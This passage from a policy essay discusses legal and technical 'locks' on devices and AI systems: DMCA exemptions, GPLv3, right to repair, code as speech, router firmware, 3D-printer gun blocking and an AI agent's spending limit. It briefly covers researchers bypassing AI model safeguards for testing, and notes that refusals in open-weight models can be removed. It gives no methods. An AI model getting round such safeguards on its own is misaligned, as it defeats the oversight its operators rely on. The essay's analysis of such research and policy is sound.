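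Cars are a less one-sided example. In July 2015 EPA opposed a proposed exemption that would let owners bypass the locks on their cars' software, because it feared they would disable the emission controls. Two months later the agency accused Volkswagen of hiding a defeat device in such software. The half a million altered pickups later showed that EPA's fear was reasonable. But the locks also made it harder for outsiders to discover what Volkswagen had done. Researchers at West Virginia University had come across the excess pollution by measuring the exhaust of moving cars, without reading the code.

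The Librarian granted the exemptions that October, but those for vehicles took effect a year later. The exemptions allowed people to open the lock for repair or security research, but didn't excuse violations of other laws, so removing the emission controls remained illegal. The same division makes sense for AI controls. A law can forbid an operator from running its purchasing agent without the required check and still let a researcher attack a copy of the check in a laboratory.

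AI researchers asked for a similar exemption in the 2024 round. They wanted to bypass the safeguards of generative AI models to test them for bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protection for such work. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, considered the research important but recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice that October.

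Her main reason was that section 1201 didn't seem to be the obstacle. The researchers' problem was mostly that AI companies could close their accounts for breaking the terms of service, and an exemption from copyright law wouldn't have prevented that. The refusal therefore doesn't mean that testing an AI model's safeguards is illegal, but it leaves researchers dependent on the companies whose products they want to criticise. They can ask for a new exemption in the next round, due in 2027, but a promise from developers not to suspend or sue good-faith testers would probably help them more.

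Licence terms also need an exception for testing. Read literally, a clause that forbids users from removing a model's safety measures would forbid the kind of test Qi and colleagues used to show that the TAR safeguard was weaker than claimed.

### The owner's case against locks

The GNU General Public License version 3 (GPLv3), a widely used free-software licence from 2007, gives device owners a claim that conflicts directly with tamper resistance. The Free Software Foundation wrote it partly in response to TiVo, whose video recorders used free software but wouldn't run any version that TiVo hadn't signed. Buyers could read and edit the program, but they couldn't run the edited version on their recorders.

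Under GPLv3, a company that sells a consumer device containing the licensed software must supply whatever the buyer needs to install a modified version, including any keys. The best argument for this rule is that if only the manufacturer can change the software, it can remove a feature, add surveillance or stop fixing security flaws after the sale, and the owner's only recourse is to buy another device.

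Two exceptions in GPLv3 could allow some mandatory controls. The rule doesn't apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can install modified software, for example because the program is in read-only memory. A permanent 5,000-euro rule would qualify, but nobody could then fix the currency fault. The licence also allows a network to refuse access to a modified device that breaks the network's rules. If the spending check were a consumer product, its owner could change the program, but the bank could then withhold its payment credential, so the owner couldn't spend the bank's credit with the device. The workshop couldn't rely on the GPLv3 rule for equipment designed for businesses.

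Some people in the free-software world disagreed with the rule, including Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and kept it under the older version of the licence. He thought a manufacturer that shared its improvements to the software should be free to decide what its own hardware would run.

The right-to-repair movement makes the more limited demand that owners and independent shops get the parts, manuals and software they need to repair a product. Oregon's 2024 law also restricts "parts pairing", in which a device rejects a working spare part until the manufacturer approves it. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and two states sued John Deere, alleging that only its dealers could get the one software tool that performs every repair on its tractors. A farmer whose harvester stops in August may lose part of the crop while waiting for a dealer.

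A law can accommodate both repair and mandatory controls if it distinguishes repairing a machine from disabling its controls. Colorado's 2023 law on farm equipment gives farmers access to repair tools but doesn't authorise them to permanently deactivate safety notifications or put a machine permanently out of compliance with emissions rules. The word "permanently" matters because a mechanic may have to switch off a control for an hour to find a fault.

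A ban on removing controls can also protect users from developers. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) describes AB 2561, which forbids an operating system or application from undoing a user's privacy choices, including through an update, without the user's consent.

### A right to compute

Montana went further in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act. Under the act, state and local governments may restrict the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply to laws. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, has adopted a version for other states, and legislators in New Hampshire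 and Ohio have proposed their own.

Supporters argue that people now need computers to speak, work and run a business, so a government that can stop a computer can interfere with all three. They also point out that legislators tend to regulate new technology before they understand it. Under a demanding test, the government must first show evidence of harm and explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

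The act would probably not stop a well-designed control on a dangerous system. Preventing an attack on the power grid is a compelling interest, and the act requires a risk management policy for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. A rule requiring a state licence for every processor in Montana would be much harder to defend. But the act restricts only Montana's state and local governments. Congress could still require chip licences, and an insurer could still refuse to cover the workshop's agent without a spending limit. A state that wanted to protect owners from controls imposed by private companies would need a different law.

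### Code as speech

Developers can also argue that a ban on removing controls, or a duty to build them, violates their freedom of speech. A US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. On this view, the government may not require a programmer to include a refusal or a hidden mark, just as it may not tell an author what to write.

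Courts have so far distinguished between what code expresses and what it does when a computer runs it. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that the program was speech but found that the law targeted what the program did. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit likewise rejected a general First Amendment challenge to section 1201 by the security researcher Matthew Green and the engineer Andrew Huang. Someone could still argue that the section is unconstitutional in a particular case.

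Whether the law can require a developer to write code is less settled. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to write software that would disable the protections against guessing the passcode on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that this would be compelled speech. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and withdrew its request, so no court decided the question. The case shows that a government may want to remove a control that the developer wants to keep.

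By this reasoning, a spending limit should be easy to defend because it concerns payments and doesn't restrict what the model writes. A law about what a model may tell people would face much stronger objections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that courts have blocked two California laws about deceptive election content. The hidden mark falls in between. It contains only facts about a file's origin, and US courts usually allow governments to require such facts in commercial products. A volunteer who publishes a model for free could argue more convincingly than a large company that he isn't engaged in commerce.

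Mandatory controls can also affect users' rights. Some people who can't speak because of illness use AI-generated voices. Disability Rights California objected that a mark on the recordings would present the person's own words as synthetic and could reveal a disability to strangers. Legislators responded with an exemption until 2029 for systems designed mainly as assistive technology, and a $50,000 penalty for developers that falsely claim it.

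### TP-Link's routers

A 2016 settlement about home internet routers suggests a way to reconcile a mandatory control with an owner's freedom. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the power and frequencies of a router's radio to prevent interference with other equipment. Some modified devices had interfered with the weather radar that warns airports of dangerous winds.

The FCC therefore required manufacturers to protect the radio settings of certain routers against changes by users. In early guidance, it also asked them how they kept users from installing third-party firmware, which is software that doesn't come from the manufacturer. Many owners rely on such firmware, for example to get security updates after a manufacturer has stopped supplying them. The FCC later explained that it hadn't meant to ban third-party firmware, but TP-Link had found it simpler to lock all the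 software on its routers than to lock only the radio settings.

TP-Link had separately broken the radio rules, because a country setting on some of its routers let American users exceed the legal power limits. In August 2016 it agreed to pay $200,000 and fix the problem. It also promised to work with chip makers and the open-source community so that customers could install third-party firmware while the radio limits stayed in place. The FCC didn't require the whole industry to do the same.

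Linksys had already shown that this was technically possible. It stored the radio limits on some of its routers separately from the rest of the software, so owners could replace the operating system without changing the limits.

The narrow lock suits a router because the limits are a few numbers, and very few owners have a legitimate reason to exceed them. All signals must also leave through the same radio, so a lock there provides complete mediation without controlling the rest of the device. The FCC can check that the lock works by measuring the signal, whatever software the router runs.

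### Printers that refuse to make guns

Bills from 2026 would require 3D printers to recognise and refuse designs for gun parts. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, included such a requirement in her budget proposal in January. Washington's HB 2321, as introduced, required blocking that even a user with significant technical skill couldn't defeat. California's AB 2047 would have the state approve the detection software and make it a crime to disable the blocking.

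The case for these bills is that a printed gun has no serial number and its maker doesn't have to pass a background check. Most buyers of a ready-made printer never alter its software, so even an imperfect block could stop a teenager who has found a design online. A determined gunsmith would get past it, but has other ways to make a gun.

The main objection is that a printer can't determine what an object is for. It receives instructions for moving a nozzle, and many gun parts resemble brackets, tubes or toy parts. Suppose one print in 100,000 is a gun part, and the software blocks 99% of gun parts and 1% of everything else. In ten million prints, it would block 99 of 100 gun parts and about 100,000 harmless objects, or about a thousand harmless objects for every gun part. People making guns could also alter a design until the software no longer recognised it, while someone printing a bracket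 might not know why it had been blocked.

A lock with that error rate would need frequent overrides or updates, and somebody would have to maintain the list of forbidden shapes. Owners worry that manufacturers will inspect their designs and use the lock to exclude competitors' software and materials. The requirement is hard to combine with open-source firmware. Hobbyists build printers from ordinary motors and circuit boards, so there may be no single manufacturer to install the lock and no part that every print must pass through.

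Machines can block banknotes more easily than gun designs. Many colour photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, which they recognise partly by a pattern of small circles that central banks print on them for this purpose. The copier doesn't have to judge whether a picture could serve as money. A lock against gun designs can't rely on a similar pattern, because nobody can make criminals include one.

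### A narrow lock for AI

An AI system can have a narrow lock if the dangerous action passes through one small component and the rule for that component is precise. The prospects differ a great deal between the controls discussed so far:

| Control | What the lock would cover | What the owner could still change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The bank's check and payment credential | The model, its instructions and its other tools | Good, if the bank handles every payment |
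| Chip location check | A signing key in the chip | All the software that runs on the chip | Useful against smuggling, but weaker against someone who can extract the key |
| Hidden mark from a hosted image model | The marking step on the provider's servers | The finished picture | Every new picture gets a mark, but people can remove it later |
| Hidden mark from an open-weight image model | Nothing that stays out of the owner's reach | The marking step and the model itself | Depends on the owner's cooperation |
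| Refusals in open-weight models | No separate component | The weights, and with them the refusals | Poor |

The spending limit is the closest match to the router. The bank account corresponds to the radio, and the workshop can replace the model or rewrite its instructions without affecting the limit. The owner's wish to modify the agent conflicts little with the insurer's wish to cap its losses, because they concern different parts of the system. A contract would still have to forbid the workshop from opening a second account elsewhere.

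A rule such as "don't help anyone build a weapon" is more like the printer bills. A conversation about chemistry can be homework or preparation for an attack, and the model's weights contain no separate component to lock. To make such a rule binding on someone's own computer, a government would have to control nearly all the software on it, which would defeat the purpose of leaving the rest open. A provider can enforce the rule better on a hosted model, but this makes its customers less independent.

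Even a narrow lock shouldn't be secret. Owners could have the right to read the locked program and attack a copy of it in an empty test account, while the bank accepts only the approved version for real payments. The workshop could then prove to the vendor that the check was counting Swedish kronor as euros, but it couldn't raise its own limit.
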